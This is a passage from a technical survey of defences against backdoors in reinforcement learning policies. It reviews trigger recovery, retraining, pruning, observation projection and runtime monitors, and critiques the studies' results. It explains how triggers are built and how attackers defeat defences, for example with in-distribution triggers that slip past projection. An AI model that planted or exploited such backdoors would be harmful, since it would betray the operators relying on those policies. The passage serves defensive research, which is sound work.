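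They should also test with the trigger presented in several ways, because a test that uses only one pattern could greatly underestimate how much of a backdoor remains. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, deleting records from offline-trained policies increased the damage from a single 10-step trigger by 23 percentage points on average. When the trigger appeared at every tenth step instead, the increase was 58 points.

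Finally, the researchers should compare the policy's actions in triggered states with both the harmful action and the correct one. If the actions move away from the harmful one without approaching the correct one, the policy has forgotten the attacker's behaviour but hasn't learned the correct behaviour.

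## Recovering the trigger and retraining the policy against it

Clean data contains no triggered states, but a developer who reconstructs the trigger can add it to ordinary states and train the policy to act correctly in them.

The linear policy from the discussion of clean fine-tuning shows how much retraining against the trigger helps. Its action is a = w · s + u · z, where z is 1 if the trigger is present and u is the backdoor. Suppose w already produces the recorded action in clean states. The developer takes a clean record, sets z to 1 and keeps the recorded action. The error is u, so each training step multiplies u by 1 − η. At a learning rate η of 0.0003, u halves in about 2,300 steps, compared with 23 million steps with weak weight decay alone.

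A reconstructed trigger is rarely exact. If it activates the same feature at a fraction c of its full strength, the error is c · u and the gradient is c² · u, so halving u takes 1/c² times as long. That is about 230,000 steps when c is 0.1, and when c is zero, training never changes the backdoor.

Only Gong and colleagues tested any of these methods on policies from offline reinforcement learning, and the method they tested was Neural Cleanse. The other experiments, all in simulation, used policies from online reinforcement learning or imitation learning.

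### Looking for a pattern that forces one action

Neural Cleanse (2019) recovers triggers from image classifiers, where a typical backdoor gives every triggered picture the same label. For each label y, the method looks for a mask m and a pattern p that turn any picture x into that label while covering as little of it as possible. It minimises

Σ loss[f((1 − m) · x + m · p), y] + λ · |m|

where f is the network and λ sets the penalty for a larger mask. If one label needs a much smaller mask than the others, the method reports that mask and pattern as a likely trigger. It needs the network's weights and some clean pictures, but no simulator.

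To use Neural Cleanse on a policy, researchers treat each possible action as a label. This suits a video game with a few buttons but not a robot with continuous torques. Neural Cleanse identified none of Gong and colleagues' nine Hopper policies or nine Half-Cheetah policies, and only one of nine for each of Walker2D and Carla-Lane. Gong and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of a fixed target action.

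*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested Neural Cleanse on Atari policies whose backdoor forces one chosen action. On a scale from 0 to 1, the recovered triggers' similarity to the real ones was 0.27 in Pong, 0.30 in Breakout and 0.22 in Space Invaders. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) points out that a small mask is weak evidence of a backdoor, because small meaningless disturbances can also change a network's output.

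Retraining against the wrong pattern can harm a policy. When Chen, Chin and colleagues tried to repair a Breakout policy with Neural Cleanse in their Plan2Cleanse experiments, its return fell from 16.3 to 6.5 with the trigger present and from 22.9 to 8.2 without it.

### Searching for an opponent's trigger moves

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) looks for triggers made of an opponent's moves by training a new opponent against the suspect policy, which stays fixed. The new opponent's reward is the negative of the suspect policy's reward.

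1. The opponent moves freely for 10 steps in games between humanoids, or 40 in games between four-legged robots.
2. It then stands still for 50 steps while the algorithm adds up the suspect policy's rewards. The wait is necessary because a triggered policy may take dozens of steps to fail.
3. The opponent receives a bonus of 1,000 if the suspect policy failed and a penalty of 1,000 if it did not.

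A humanoid fails if it falls. For four-legged robots, failure means an unusually low return, which the algorithm measures as

(x − median) / (1.4826 · MAD) ≥ 4

where x is the return with its sign reversed. The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) come from 500 episodes against an inactive opponent.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean policies for each game and type of robot. They classified every policy correctly by repeating the search from many random starting conditions. A single start found a trigger at least 11.6% of the time for four-legged robots and 36.6% for humanoids. At 11.6%, a developer would need about 25 independent starts for a 95% chance of finding a trigger. Guo and colleagues also report that three starts were enough to expose every backdoor, which would require a much higher success rate per start. The lower rates may come from the weaker backdoors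 they also tested, which make the policy stand still or act randomly.

Plan2Cleanse replaces the trained opponent with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that simulates many sequences of moves and extends the most promising ones. For each new move, it either tries something random or picks a move close to the most damaging one so far. It scores the opponent's move a in state s as

Q(s, a) = −r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

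where r is the suspect policy's reward. A move therefore scores highly if at least one continuation ruins the suspect policy, even if the move itself does little damage.

Chen, Chin and colleagues compared the two methods on policies they had backdoored by imitation learning. Some policies played Run to Goal, and others controlled a simulated wireless network, where the trigger was a sequence of signals from one user's device. The table shows the share of random starts from which each method found a trigger within 1,000 episodes.

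| Setting | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged robots | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, trigger almost always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse did much better when the trigger was unreliable. With four-legged robots, random moves worked about as well as PolicyCleanse, so they are worth trying before a more complicated search. Plan2Cleanse detected no triggers in clean policies.

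The sequences it found were related to the real triggers but weren't close copies. For humanoids, the average distance from the real trigger was 2.5 for these sequences and 3.7 for sequences from ordinary play.

To repair a policy, PolicyCleanse first collects episodes in which the recovered trigger makes the policy fail. It then finds better actions for the states in those episodes, either by further reinforcement learning or by querying a trusted policy. Finally, it retrains the suspect policy by behaviour cloning on a mixture of corrected and normal episodes.

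Plan2Cleanse stores the dangerous moves it has found and doesn't change the policy's weights. If the opponent makes a similar move after deployment, Plan2Cleanse simulates several alternatives to the policy's action and takes the best one. With the trigger present, this raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse. With four-legged robots, PolicyCleanse did better, at 40.3% compared with 31.3% for Plan2Cleanse.

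A clean humanoid policy facing the same trigger won only 47.0% of its games, so some of Plan2Cleanse's improvement must come from planning ahead, which would help any policy. Planning also takes a lot of computation, about 2,000 simulated steps (500 simulations of four steps each) for each robot action it replaces. In the simpler network simulation, planning took 26 milliseconds per action, which is fast enough for that application.

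### Using inflated value estimates to find the trigger

BIRD finds the trigger by exploiting the inflated value estimates that false rewards produce. Given the policy π and its value network Q, it looks for a change Δ to the state that maximises the average of

Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ))

over the states the policy visits, with penalties for changes that are large or scattered. In a backdoored policy, the trigger should produce a high estimate. In a clean policy, a change that raises the estimate should improve the policy's play or have little effect.

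BIRD then runs the policy with Δ added at every step and calculates

φ = (return with Δ − return without Δ) / (largest possible difference in return)

It reports a backdoor if φ is −0.9 or lower. Chen, Guo and colleagues chose this threshold for policies that play almost perfectly. They recommend a more conservative threshold for weaker policies, a group that would include many policies trained offline.

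BIRD was tested on ten policies per task, five of them backdoored. Its F1 score was 1.0 for Space Invaders and for teams trained with COMA, 0.91 for the Atari game Qbert and 0.67 for You Shall Not Pass. Flagging all ten policies as backdoored would also have scored 0.67, so the You Shall Not Pass result is no evidence that BIRD can detect that backdoor.

The Qbert score means that BIRD found all five backdoors and wrongly flagged one of the five clean policies. That sample is too small to estimate a false alarm rate. But if the rate were one in five and 1% of downloaded policies had backdoors, about 95% of the alarms would be false.

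The same study tried using the size of the recovered trigger instead of the fall in return. Its best reported F1 scores for this measure were between 0.26 and 0.57. These can't be the best possible, because a threshold loose enough to flag every policy would have scored 0.67.

Policies retrained on the recovered trigger alone learned to resist it but remained vulnerable to the real one. However, both triggers strongly activated many of the same units in the network. BIRD therefore zeroes the weights of the 10 to 30 units that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger. It then retrains the whole policy online with true rewards, periodically adding the recovered trigger and keeping the policy's behaviour in clean states close to the original.

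The table shows average returns for the Atari games and winning percentages for the other tasks. In the last column, the real trigger is present at every step.

| Task | Without trigger: before, after BIRD | With trigger: before, after BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298, then 320 | 8, then 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610, then 529 | 19, then 543 |
| Qbert | 13,488, then 13,389 | 150, then 12,694 |
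| Seaquest | 1,719, then 1,741 | 146, then 1,686 |
| QMIX (cooperative) | 74.4, then 70.2 | 6.5, then 70.9 |
| COMA (cooperative) | 93.0, then 89.2 | 1.3, then 90.7 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8, then 48.2 | 16.5, then 46.7 |
| Sumo | 28.9, then 27.2 | 11.2, then 25.1 |
| Run to Goal, four-legged robots | 49.7, then 44.2 | 22.5, then 43.1 |

Resetting the units raised the retrained COMA teams' win rate in games with the trigger present from 6.7% to 90.7%.

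Chen, Chin and colleagues later ran BIRD on different Atari backdoors. In Pong, it raised the return with the trigger present from 0.03 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect score. In Breakout, it raised the return with the trigger from 16.3 to 19.9 but lowered the return without it from 22.9 to 19.9. Their table gives identical averages and standard deviations for BIRD with and without the trigger, so the two sets of results may not be separate measurements.

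### Learning from failures in deployment

SHINE doesn't need to invent a trigger, because it studies an environment where the trigger already appears.

1. Run the policy and record its episodes, some of which end in failure.
2. Train a model to predict each episode's return from its steps. The model gives each step a weight, and the steps with the highest weights in failed episodes probably contain the trigger.
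3. For those steps, hide as much of the observation as possible without changing the policy's action. The parts that have to stay visible, averaged over the steps, form the recovered trigger.
4. Retrain the policy in the same environment, limiting how much its behaviour changes in states that appear clean.

In Pong, 20 failed episodes and 180 successful ones were enough for SHINE. Twenty failures are acceptable in a game, but on a real vehicle they could mean 20 accidents. Yuan and colleagues describe SHINE as a way to prevent further damage after an attack.

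They also tried simply retraining the policy in the environment containing the trigger. Their result can be compared with an experiment by Chen, Guo and colleagues, who retrained policies online in an environment without the trigger. The table shows performance with the trigger present, measured by returns for the first two games and winning percentages for the rest.

| Task | Ordinary retraining without the trigger | Ordinary retraining with the trigger | SHINE |
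|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 8, then 11 | 16, then 20 | 29 |
| Space Invaders | 19, then 21 | 108, then 639 | 833 |
| QMIX | 6.5, then 6.7 | 19.6, then 82.6 | 99.1 |
| COMA | 1.3, then 5.3 | 62.0, then 88.9 | 92.3 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 16.5, then 18.4 | 17.9, then 27.8 | 48.2 |
| Sumo | 11.2, then 12.5 | 10.4, then 23.6 | 32.4 |
| Run to Goal, four-legged robots | 22.5, then 21.5 | 16.2, then 37.6 | 52.4 |

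The two studies trained different policies and showed the trigger at different rates, so the changes in the backdoors' strength are more informative than the absolute levels. Retraining weakened all the backdoors when it included the trigger, but left them almost intact when it didn't. Although none of these policies came from offline reinforcement learning, the results are good evidence that online training corrects a backdoor mainly when the policy encounters the trigger.

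Yu, Yin and colleagues completely removed a backdoor in Space Invaders by retraining the policy. They may have included the trigger during retraining.

SHINE outperformed ordinary retraining in every task and kept clean performance about the same or better. Part of the gain probably comes from the extra training, since the repaired policy in Space Invaders earned 833 with the trigger present, more than the original policy's 685 without it.

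These results need independent confirmation. Chen, Chin and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's reported Atari performance, despite using its official code and exchanging several emails with its first author.

### What SHINE's guarantee assumes

The first of SHINE's two theoretical guarantees is that the retrained policy earns at least as much reward as the original in the environment with the trigger. An unchanged policy would also satisfy this, so it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

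The second part limits the change in clean return:

|J_new − J_old| ≤ C · max KL

Here J is the clean return and C is a constant. The KL divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in a state, and the maximum is over clean states.

The training procedure doesn't fully meet the conditions for this bound. It limits only the average KL divergence, so the policy could still change drastically in a few rare states. It also uses the recovered trigger to decide which states are clean. If the trigger is wrong, training may classify triggered states as clean and preserve the harmful behaviour in them.

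The bound itself is also wrong. Suppose a policy makes one decision between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. The old policy chooses each half the time, and the new one chooses the better action with probability 0.5 + d. The return changes by d, but the KL divergence is only about 2d². The bound then requires d ≤ 2Cd², which is false for any positive d smaller than 1/(2C).

A correct version of the bound uses the square root of the KL divergence. Limiting the divergence still protects the clean return, but less strongly, since making the limit 100 times smaller makes the bound only 10 times tighter. Chen, Guo and colleagues rely on the same inequality to justify BIRD's retraining.

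### Working without a simulator

Someone who trained a policy offline may have only a dataset and the policy. The table shows what each method needs.

| Method | Access to the policy | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights | Clean observations and a list of possible actions |
| PolicyCleanse | Ability to run it, and weights for the repair | Simulator with a controllable opponent |
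| BIRD | Weights and value network | Simulator without the trigger |
| SHINE | Weights | Environment where the trigger appears |
| Plan2Cleanse | Ability to run it | Simulator, also during deployment |

BIRD's search could probably run without a simulator, because it needs only states, a policy and a value network. The dataset contains the states. A developer who used CQL, IQL or BCQ already has a value network, but behaviour cloning doesn't produce one.

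Nobody appears to have tried this on offline-trained policies, and it may not work well. BIRD assumes that the attacker used an extremely high false reward, but the false reward in Gong and colleagues' attack isn't extreme. The trigger's estimated value might therefore be no higher than a good clean state's. Offline value estimates are also unreliable for unfamiliar states, so the search could find patterns that have nothing to do with a backdoor.

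Unlike someone who receives only a finished policy, the developer can search the training file for the recovered pattern. If a candidate trigger matches thousands of records with unusual actions, the developer has strong evidence of poisoning without running the policy.

To measure how much harm a candidate trigger does, the developer could replace the simulator with a learned dynamics model (a world model). If this model is trained on the poisoned file, its predictions may not show the harm. Zhao and colleagues' poisoned transitions keep the original next state, so the model would predict that the harmful action is safe in a triggered state.

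The developer can reduce this problem by training the model on trusted records and showing the trigger only to the policy. At each step, the policy chooses the action π(s + Δ), and the model predicts the result of taking that action in the unaltered state s. This is realistic for false sensor readings, which change what the policy observes but not the robot's actual position. The model may still be inaccurate because trusted records contain few examples of the harmful action.

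Errors also compound. If they grow by 10% per step, they are about 1.5 times as large after four steps and 300 times as large after 60. A learned model therefore suits Plan2Cleanse's four-step repairs better than PolicyCleanse, whose shortest search lasts 60 steps. Chen, Chin and colleagues argue that short simulations can tolerate moderate inaccuracies, but their robustness tests kept the simulated physics exact and changed only the rewards, by adding noise or giving them only at the end of an episode.

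A developer who knows the trigger may be able to retrain the policy without a dynamics model. They can take a clean transition (s, a, r, s′), add the trigger to s, and keep everything else. If the trigger is a false reading or an irrelevant sign beside the road, the recorded action is still correct. This doesn't work if the trigger changes the task. For example, if the trigger is an opponent that stops moving, the best response may also change, and the developer then needs new examples of good play.

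Since a recovered trigger is usually inexact, the developer should add many variations of it to the retraining data and consider resetting the affected units, as BIRD does. They should also hold some trusted records out of retraining and compare the repaired policy's actions on them with and without the trigger. This test can reveal a failed repair, but it can't show that the policy would resist a different trigger.

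### Detecting a backdoor from the network itself

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise backdoored networks. *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced such a method for policies. As Chen, Chin and colleagues describe it, the developer starts with policies already labelled as clean or backdoored. The method uses observations to extract features from each policy, and a classifier learns to estimate from these features the probability that a new policy has a backdoor. The method needs clean data as well as access to the policy's parameters.

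TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA with evaluations run by the standards institute NIST, has also included rounds on detecting backdoors in reinforcement learning policies.

An offline developer could build the necessary collection without a simulator by training some policies on a trusted dataset and others on copies of it that they had poisoned. This could mean training dozens or hundreds of policies, and the classifier might recognise only backdoors similar to those the developer included. The classifier also wouldn't reveal the trigger, so a developer who got a positive result could reject the policy but would have no triggered states with which to repair it.

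## Pruning neurons and projecting observations

Retraining a policy against a trigger requires the developer to find the trigger first. Two other defences, pruning and projection, are meant to block the trigger even if the developer hasn't found it. Pruning deletes units that the network hardly uses on clean data, because the backdoor may depend on them. Projection leaves the network unchanged and removes from each observation any variation that doesn't occur in clean observations.

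The pruning results below come from image and speech classifiers. The projection results come mostly from online reinforcement learning, but one experiment used offline-trained policies.

### Fine-pruning

A backdoor needs some part of the network to recognise the trigger. Earlier work on classifiers found that triggered pictures activate units that stay at zero on clean pictures. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) turned this finding into a defence.

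1. Run the network on clean data and record each unit's average activation.
2. Delete the unit with the lowest average and measure performance on clean data again.
3. Repeat until clean performance falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

They pruned only the last convolutional layer, because deletions there have the largest effect on the network's behaviour.

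Pruning first removes units that no input activates, which changes nothing. It then removes units that only the trigger activates, which disables the backdoor without reducing accuracy on clean inputs. After that, it begins removing units that clean inputs need. The developer can't see where the second phase ends, so they have to keep pruning until accuracy drops. In the three classifiers tested, the backdoor stopped working after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's units.

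Liu and colleagues also built backdoors that use the same neurons as normal behaviour. Pruning alone failed against these. In face recognition, the backdoor kept working until clean accuracy was below 23%. Fine-tuning on clean data helped because, with the neurons shared, it also changed the weights that the backdoor relied on. The table shows results for the full method.

| Classifier | Backdoor | Attack success: before, after | Clean accuracy: before, after |
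|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Separate units | 100%, then 0% | 97.8%, then 97.8% |
| Speech | Separate units | 77.0%, then 2.0% | 99.0%, then 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | Separate units | 99.1%, then 28.8% | 84.9%, then 87.3% |
| Faces | Shared units | 99.8%, then 0% | 97.4%, then 97.7% |
| Speech | Shared units | 78.0%, then 0% | 98.8%, then 98.6% |
| Traffic signs | Shared units | 89.9%, then 36.6% | 82.0%, then 87.4% |

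The traffic sign results are the weakest, and they are probably the best guide to how well the defense would work on robots. The attacker could succeed with any wrong answer for traffic signs but needed a particular one in the other two tasks. A backdoor that makes a robot fall over is like the traffic sign attack because it doesn't need to cause one particular wrong action.

Liu and colleagues don't claim that fine-pruning will stop every attack. They suggest a stronger version that adds random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would destroy any backdoor, but also everything else the network had learned, so the developer would in effect be retraining from scratch.

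### Why pruning may not suit a policy

Gong and colleagues didn't try pruning on their offline-trained policies. Ma and colleagues explored two defences against their own backdoors in online reinforcement learning, and concluded that standard deep-learning defences are ineffective there because this kind of training is unstable. Two defences and one family of attacks are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

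BIRD's repairs, which included resetting units, are more encouraging. But BIRD uses a recovered trigger to choose the units, while fine-pruning relies on guesses from clean data alone.

That guess may be harder to get right for a policy. Control networks can be small. The radio-network controller described below, for example, has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. A Half-Cheetah policy receives only 17 numbers. Gong and colleagues put their trigger in velocity readings that the policy needs at every step of normal running, so the units that process those readings are active on clean data too.

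Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor can also depend on how strongly a unit is active. Suppose a unit's output is between 0 and 2 on clean inputs and reaches 5 when the trigger is present. If the next layer responds only to values above 4, the unit carries the backdoor, but its clean average is high enough that pruning will keep it. The white patch in Carla-Lane is a more promising target for pruning because the activation clustering results there suggest that some units respond specifically to it.

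Pruning the units with the lowest average activation can remove rare but useful skills, just as deleting unusual records can. A unit that outputs 5 in one step out of 1,000 and 0 in the rest averages 0.005, so pruning would delete it before a unit that constantly outputs 0.01 and contributes almost nothing. The first unit might belong to a backdoor or to a useful skill, and clean activations alone aren't enough to tell which.

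### How small errors add up

A classifier that gets one extra picture in 1,000 wrong after pruning has lost 0.1% of its accuracy. If a policy makes a fatal mistake with the same probability at each step, its chance of completing a 1,000-step episode is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

Most mistakes aren't fatal, and Gong and colleagues' policies often recovered from single bad actions. The worst case is severe, though. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, use a bound that applies to any alteration of a policy. Let d be the average difference between the old and new action probabilities, added up over the actions. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the discounted return can fall by up to

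d / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and a difference of only 0.01 could in principle cost all of it.

Their toy example shows how one decision can do this. An agent can step left, which earns nothing at first but a reward at every later step, or right, which earns 1 immediately and nothing afterward. With γ = 0.99, going left is worth 99. An attacker who presents the trigger once, at the start, reduces the return to 1. A defence that blocks the trigger at almost every step may therefore still fail.

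A developer who prunes a policy should run whole episodes to decide when to stop. Without a simulator, they can only check whether the pruned policy still reproduces the actions in trusted records, which doesn't show how errors accumulate over an episode.

### Projecting each observation

Bharti and colleagues designed projection for someone who has downloaded a finished policy and lacks the resources to retrain it. This person can run the policy for a while where no attacker can present the trigger, such as on a closed test track.

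1. Run the policy there and collect n clean states.
2. Subtract the average state from each one and calculate the covariance matrix, Σ = (1/n) · Σⱼ sⱼ sⱼᵀ, which records how the readings vary together.
3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors, u₁ to u_D, where D is the number of readings. These are perpendicular directions, and each has an eigenvalue λ that gives the variance along it.
4. Keep the k directions with the largest eigenvalues. Together they form the clean subspace.
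5. After deployment, replace each observation s with its projection, P(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ (uᵢ · s), summed over the k directions, and give this to the policy.

Suppose a state has three readings, measured from their averages. The first, x, is a joint's angle. The other two, y and z, are speeds that nearly always agree. In clean data, the variance is 4 along x, 1 along the direction in which both speeds rise together, and 0.01 along the direction in which they differ. The developer keeps the first two directions. Projection then leaves the angle alone and replaces both speeds with their average:

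P(x, y, z) = (x, (y + z)/2, (y + z)/2)

The table shows what happens when an attacker adds different triggers to the state (2, 1, 1).

| Trigger added | Observation | After projection | Effect on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | Not applicable |
| (0, 3, −3) | (2, 4, −2) | (2, 1, 1) | Removed completely |
| (0, 3, 3) | (2, 4, 4) | (2, 4, 4) | Not removed at all |
| (0, 3, 0) | (2, 4, 1) | (2, 2.5, 2.5) | Partly removed |

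The last trigger, which resembles the one Zhao and colleagues used, raises one speed reading and leaves a correlated one unchanged. Projection makes the two readings agree again, but both are now too high. The backdoor should stop working if it responds to the disagreement, but it may survive if it responds to high speeds. The policy is also acting on false readings.

### What the guarantee covers

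Bharti and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

V_clean − V_projected ≤ [L / (1 − γ)²] · √(λ_{k+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

V_clean is the policy's discounted return without a trigger. V_projected is its return with projection while the attacker presents the trigger. L limits how quickly the policy's action probabilities can change as the state changes. The eigenvalues under the square root are those of the discarded directions, so the first term accounts for the return lost by discarding genuine information. The second term, ε, is the error from estimating the subspace with limited data. Halving ε takes four times as many clean states, and increasing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 takes 10,000 times as many.

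The proof assumes that the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions. Then P(s + δ) = P(s), so the policy takes the same actions whether or not the trigger is present. The proof doesn't cover triggers with any part inside the clean subspace.

Even if the assumption holds, the bound can be too loose to be useful. In the three-reading example, with L = 1 and γ = 0.99, the first term is 10,000 × √0.01 = 1,000, although no policy can earn more than 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the variance in the discarded directions could be at most 0.000001. The bound is therefore useful mainly when clean data barely varies in those directions.

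One of Bharti and colleagues' two tests fits this description well. In it, a policy played the Atari game Boxing from 32 bytes of the game's memory, and the trigger changed a byte that is always zero in normal play. In the other test, projection removed a white square from the corner of the Breakout screen. Bharti and colleagues report that the defence performed well in both games. The policies came from online reinforcement learning and chose from a short list of actions. The theorem assumes such a list, so strictly it doesn't apply to a robot's continuous torques.

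### The test on offline-trained policies

In reply to reviewers, Gong and colleagues applied projection to policies from all nine of their offline algorithms except TD3+BC, presenting the trigger at every 20th step. The table shows the return with the trigger present, before and after projection. The last row, calculated from their figures, compares the total gain from projection with the total return lost to the trigger.

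| Algorithm | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D | Carla-Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 1,950, then 1,999 | 3,371, then 3,555 | 2,230, then 2,314 | 4, then 30 |
| Behaviour cloning | 911, then 1,502 | 3,168, then 2,964 | 423, then 641 | 365, then 401 |
| BCQ | 1,854, then 1,864 | 3,214, then 3,288 | 1,946, then 2,045 | 154, then 153 |
| BEAR | 1,379, then 1,433 | 3,090, then 4,021 | 2,159, then 2,200 | −13, then 3 |
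| CQL | 2,024, then 2,191 | 4,016, then 4,001 | 2,953, then 2,890 | 347, then 389 |
| IQL | 2,691, then 2,655 | 3,169, then 3,625 | 1,111, then 1,302 | 398, then 410 |
| PLAS-P | 1,937, then 2,412 | 3,097, then 3,184 | 586, then 580 | −98, then −36 |
| SAC-off | 449, then 450 | −318, then −312 | 566, then 560 | −20, then −16 |
| Share of loss recovered | 16% | 21% | 12% | 60% |

On Hopper, the behaviour cloning policy gained 591 points, more than any other policy on that task. But it earned 3,544 without a trigger, so it recovered less than a quarter of its loss. The CQL policy on Walker2D did slightly worse with projection. BEAR accounts for most of the improvement on Half-Cheetah, where the other seven policies recovered only 9% of their combined loss.

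The difference between the robots and the car fits the theory. A Carla-Lane image contains 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 numbers, so there are many directions in which clean images barely vary, and the trigger is always the same white patch. The robots' observations have only 11 or 17 numbers. Their triggers set three velocities to median values, so the change to the state depends on what those velocities were, and much of it probably lies in directions in which clean observations also vary.

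The 60% figure for Carla-Lane is uncertain because isolated triggers did little damage there. The IQL policy lost 22 points and behaviour cloning lost 35, so modest random variation could account for much of the recovery. Gong and colleagues don't report how many directions they kept, how many clean states they used, or how the projected policies performed without a trigger. When the return fell, as with behaviour cloning on Half-Cheetah, projection may have removed information that the policy needed. They also didn't test projection against the more harmful 20-step trigger.

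### Triggers made of ordinary objects

An attacker can defeat projection by choosing an in-distribution trigger. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested one on a Breakout policy trained by online reinforcement learning. In Breakout, a ball knocks tiles out of a wall, and the trigger was one missing tile, in an arrangement that looks plausible but that the game's rules practically never produce.

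Missing tiles are a normal part of Breakout, so the directions that describe them have high variance, and projection keeps those directions. Vyas and colleagues tried sample sizes up to 32,768 and kept up to about 28,000 directions, but the triggered policy improved slightly at best. The same defence neutralised a different trigger, a white square in the corner.

In their Breakout experiments, projection also took several days, longer than training the policy. It was slow because images are large, and the work needed to find the eigenvectors grows with D³, where D is the number of values in each observation. D³ is about 5,000 for Half-Cheetah's 17 readings and 2 × 10¹³ for 28,000 pixel values. Vyas and colleagues then looked for the trigger in the policy's activations instead.

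In-distribution triggers are also a problem for pruning. A policy that plays Breakout already has units that respond to tiles and gaps, and a backdoor can probably use those units.

### Projection in a radio network

In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) report much better results in a different field, mobile networks. Some of these networks let operators install control programs from outside suppliers, and such a program may contain a backdoored policy. The policy tested in the paper received eight measurements of the connection, such as its speed and error rate, for each of the last 20 time steps (160 numbers in total), and chose between a normal action and a harmful one. The researchers trained it with DQN in episodes built from recorded network data and implanted backdoors with four attacks from the literature on online reinforcement learning.

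The triggers reduced the return from around zero to about −4.7. Projecting observations onto 20 directions restored all of the lost return for every attack. This result was almost certain, because the researchers had first removed the part of each trigger that lay inside the clean subspace. It confirms the algebra, but a real attacker has no reason to remove that part.

Uddin and colleagues then tested the unadjusted triggers. For each trigger, they divided the length of the part outside the clean subspace by the trigger's total length. This ratio is 71% for the trigger (0, 3, 0) from the earlier example. They also tried replacing projection with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each observation and reconstructs it. Unlike projection, which can represent only flat patterns, an autoencoder trained on clean data can learn curved ones.

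| Attack | Share of trigger outside the subspace | Return recovered by projection | Return recovered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Another table in the paper gives 7.5% for projection against SleeperNets, so the exact figure is uncertain. Either way, projection failed against three of the four attacks once part of the trigger lay inside the subspace.

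The autoencoder's results are promising, but the task is unusually forgiving. The harmful action is never the right choice, so a policy that ignored its observations and always chose the normal action would apparently score as well as the clean one. A defence could therefore destroy most of the useful information in an observation and still achieve full recovery. One experiment supports this. When the researchers estimated the subspace from contaminated data, it was tilted about 79 degrees on average from the clean one, yet projection still recovered the full return from the adjusted triggers. A running robot would probably fall over if its readings changed that much.

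The same doubt applies to the claim that very little clean data is enough. Uddin and colleagues report that the return recovers fully from the adjusted triggers with a sample of eight, which they describe as eight states in some places and eight episodes in others. Episodes are more plausible, because the method was supposed to keep 20 directions, and eight states with their average subtracted span at most seven.

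### Where the clean states come from

As with the correlations used to screen a dataset, a developer shouldn't estimate the clean subspace from a poisoned training file, because this can protect the trigger. In the three-reading example, suppose that 10% of the states contain the trigger (0, 3, −3), whose squared length is 18. The variance along the trigger's direction rises from 0.01 to

0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 18 = 1.63

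which is more than the variance of 1 along the direction in which the two speeds rise together. The developer would keep the trigger and discard the robot's real speed.

Uddin and colleagues observed a similar failure. When 10% of the calibration data was contaminated, recovery from the unadjusted BadRL trigger fell from 99.9% to zero. The states should therefore come from trusted records or from runs where nobody could have presented the trigger. Trusted records from another policy are a compromise, because the theorem assumes states that the deployed policy visits.

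A developer who still controls the training could use trusted states to find the subspace and project the whole training file onto it before training. The policy would never learn to rely on the discarded directions, so projecting its observations later wouldn't give it unfamiliar inputs. Any trigger outside the subspace would disappear from the poisoned records, leaving ordinary states paired with harmful actions and false rewards. The policy might then perform badly in ordinary episodes, but an acceptance test could detect that.

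## Detecting triggered behaviour while the policy runs

A backdoor may pass every earlier check, but it can do harm only by making the policy act badly when the trigger appears. A monitor running alongside the policy can detect this behaviour even if nobody knows what the trigger looks like. It compares each step with a record of normal operation and intervenes if the difference is too large.

### Unusual activations

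Vyas and colleagues, whose missing-tile trigger defeated projection in Breakout, looked for triggers in a policy's activations. They used a small grid world in which an agent has to cross a river of lava to reach a goal. When extra lava squares form a cross with the river, the backdoor activates and the agent walks into the lava. The backdoored agent and a clean one both learned online with PPO, and each succeeded about 95% of the time when the trigger was absent.

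The detector has a normal range for each of 64 units, which is the middle 96% of that unit's activations over 10,000 clean episodes. It counts the activations that fall outside these ranges and flags an episode if the count exceeds a threshold. It flagged 92% of the episodes with the trigger and 3% of those without it.

These figures may overstate the detector's performance. Vyas and colleagues tried nine pairs of limits and 80 thresholds, then reported the combination that worked best on triggered episodes. A developer has no triggered episodes, so can't choose the settings this way. The test also covered only one agent and one trigger. Because the results are for whole episodes, they don't show whether the alarm came before the agent reached the lava. The experiment also didn't include the suggested response to an alarm, which is to hand control to a human operator.

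### Drift in the action probabilities

BehaviorGuard, by Yu, Yin and colleagues, uses the probabilities that the policy gives to each action. If p_k is the current probability of action k, and μ_k and σ_k are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs, the drift score is

½ · Σ [(p_k − μ_k) / σ_k]²

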